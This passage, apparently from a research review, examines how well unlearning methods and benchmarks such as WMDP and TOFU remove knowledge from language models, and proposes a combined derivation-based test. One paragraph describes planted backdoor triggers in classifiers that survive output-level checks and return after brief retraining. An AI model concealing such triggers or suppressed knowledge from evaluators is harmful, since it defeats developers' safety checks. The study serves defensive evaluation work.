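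The study tested three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers), mainly on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model had learned the facts in general training, and they included a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning did little damage to other knowledge, the further training brought accuracy on the second group of facts back to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same training. Stronger unlearning didn't reliably prevent this recovery. On one dataset, accuracy recovered well even after RMU had severely damaged the model's other knowledge.

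The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing accounts for some correct answers on a multiple-choice test. If the original model got 60% of four-choice questions right, 88% of that would be 52.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model would still have regained most of the original's lead over guessing, about 79%.

The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before. Two of the three methods stayed below 35%, not much better than guessing, though RMU again failed. This was only one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about TOFU and EDU-RELAT, which both rely on facts learned in short additional training. Such facts may be easier to remove than those learned in general training.

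Even storing the weights less precisely, which developers often do to save memory, can undo a removal. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which this step, called quantization, revealed information that seemed to have been forgotten.

Newer work on image classifiers explains why better questions can't solve this. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no score based only on outputs can show that data is gone. For any model that passes such a test, one can build another that gives exactly the same outputs, and so also passes, but still contains all the internal features of the model before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero.

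That model is contrived, but their experiments show a similar problem in practice. They used classifiers with a planted trigger and assumed the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. Editing one layer reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Retraining without the known poisoned images left the rate at 76% to 100%, because the other 90% were still in the data. Judged by outputs, the edit was far better than retraining, but the trigger was still present in earlier layers and worked again after one to ten steps of further training.

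Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, compared the internal activity of unlearned image classifiers with that of ten retrained ones, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. On the forgotten images, a separate retrained model scored 0.800. A model unlearned with SCRUB scored only 0.517, although it got every forgotten image wrong and 99% of the others right. The original model, before unlearning, scored 0.580, so by this measure unlearning had moved it further from the retrained models.

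### Necessary and unnecessary damage

An overall average can hide large losses on knowledge close to the target. RMU changed the average MMLU score only slightly, but its virology score fell to the level of guessing. When Jin and colleagues trained their Llama model to say that it did not know about a person, its score on ordinary questions about neighbouring facts fell from 85.3 to 45.6. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues found that as one method removed knowledge of the chosen authors, performance fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts about the world.

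Such losses are not always clearly mistakes, because the knowledge a developer has to remove might include some virology. Thaker and colleagues argue more generally that if a benchmark question in the set to keep depends on something in the set to forget, a successful removal should lower the score on that question. They also criticise RWKU for assuming that the forgotten and neighbouring facts are separate.

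A polynomial can help here in principle. Losing a virology fact is part of blocking the target if the fact belongs to the chosen cut, but it is damage if the fact belongs to no derivation. Without a list of derivations, the fall in virology could be either or both. Most of it is probably damage, because a single irrelevant word was enough to disrupt the model on unrelated subjects.

### What each kind of test would have caught

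A derivation-based test queries the model to find which facts it retains, then uses a declared list of rules to calculate whether the target follows from them. The table compares this test with the four benchmarks in their original form.

| Failure | TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP | Declared facts and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts remain | Missed | Caught, if a rule covers the inference |
| The model refuses or writes nonsense | Caught only by questions about material to keep | Looks like success for the target, but the loss of other facts shows |
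| A different wording still works | Caught if someone included that wording, as RWKU often does | Missed, unless the tester tries several wordings of each fact |
| One question spoils the answer to another | Missed | Missed |
| Suppressed knowledge returns | Missed, apart from some signs in MUSE's privacy score | Missed |
| Harmless knowledge disappears | Caught, but without showing whether the loss was necessary | Caught, and separated from losses that the cut requires |

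The derivation-based test is better than a TOFU-style test at finding supporting facts that unlearning missed. If a model can't name Wyatt as Camila's child but can still identify Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, it could pass every question in a TOFU-style test. The derivation-based test catches this failure by applying the rule that if a woman's husband is a child's father, she is the child's mother.

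That advantage depends on having the right rule. A sensible list would probably not say that architects designed every building owned by a company they are known for, so it would miss the Brookfield example. Wei and colleagues' judge found it because nobody had to write the inference down beforehand. They also found that facts the model held with low confidence could make a target easier to infer, and a list that treats each fact as either present or absent cannot represent these.

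The derivation-based test's most serious weakness is that it can mistake suppression for removal. A tester can only infer from a model's answers which facts it retains. If the model retains the name of Camila's husband but refuses to give it, the tester records that fact as removed and, though the calculation itself is correct, wrongly concludes that the derivation is broken.

Deeb and Roger's test can reveal hidden facts, but only if they are independent of one another, so it deliberately excludes connections that would let a model derive one fact from another. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, and then further training on some facts might not bring back the rest.

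Benchmarks can also find problems unrelated to whether one fact implies another. MUSE checks whether a model reproduces a news article word for word and whether its probabilities show that the article was in the training data. RWKU measures fluency, which fell from 705.8 to 588.1 in the Llama model trained to say that it did not know. A list of facts and rules covers none of this, and it doesn't predict that a model will fail an unrelated question because the name of a virus is among the answers.

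### A test that combines both

The two approaches could be combined on a harmless subject, such as several invented families or novels that have no characters in common:

1. Write down the targets, the rules and the facts that must stay. Check that the original model knows each fact in several wordings and languages.
2. Divide the families into two groups with no facts in common, then remove the targets and their cuts in both.
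3. Ask about every target and supporting fact, separately and in combination with harmless questions. Calculate whether any complete derivation is left.
4. Give the model's remaining answers to a judge that hasn't seen the rules, to look for inferences that nobody declared.
5. Train the model further on the removed facts of the first group, then repeat steps 3 and 4 on the second.
6. Do the same with a model that never learned about either group. If it also improves on the second group, the further training has taught it something, and the result doesn't show that the knowledge was hidden.

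Splitting by family matters because Deeb and Roger's method needs independent facts. If a tester trained the model on Camila's marriage and then asked about her child, the model could answer correctly by making a new inference from the marriage. Training on a different family avoids this while keeping the connections within Camila's family intact.

Combining the two tests would catch failures that neither catches alone. Suppose a developer removes the cut {t0, a, d}, meaning the target, Camila's marriage to Xavier, and the fact that Wyatt and Quinn are brothers. The model can't answer questions about any of the three, so the removal passes a derivation-based test. After further training on another family, the model still can't say that Wyatt is Camila's child, so the removal would also pass a test that covered only the target. But if the model can name Camila's husband again, the target follows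 from that and the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father.

Minimal cuts are especially vulnerable to this, because restoring any one fact restores the target. If each of the three facts had an independent 20% chance of coming back, the chance of at least one returning would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. For a cut of ten facts, it would be about 89%. A developer could add some protection by removing more than the minimum. If she also removed the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, restoring the fact about Camila's marriage would no longer restore the target by itself. She would have to weigh that protection against losing another harmless fact.

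The tester should report how many targets still have at least one complete derivation before and after the further training, rather than an average over derivations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof applies to any test that uses only a model's answers, so where a retrained model is available, as it would be for invented families, the tester could also compare its internal activity with that of the unlearned model.

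Only part of this test is possible for WMDP today. Deeb and Roger have shown that the further-training step works on its questions, and a judge could look for inferences among a model's remaining answers. But step 1 requires a list of hazardous derivations, which nobody could safely publish. A developer could choose a method by running the full test on harmless subjects, then apply that method to hazardous knowledge using whatever rules a few vetted experts can supply. She would still have to assume that a method that works on families and novels also works on biology, and the contrast between invented birthdays and facts from general training gives her reason to doubt it.
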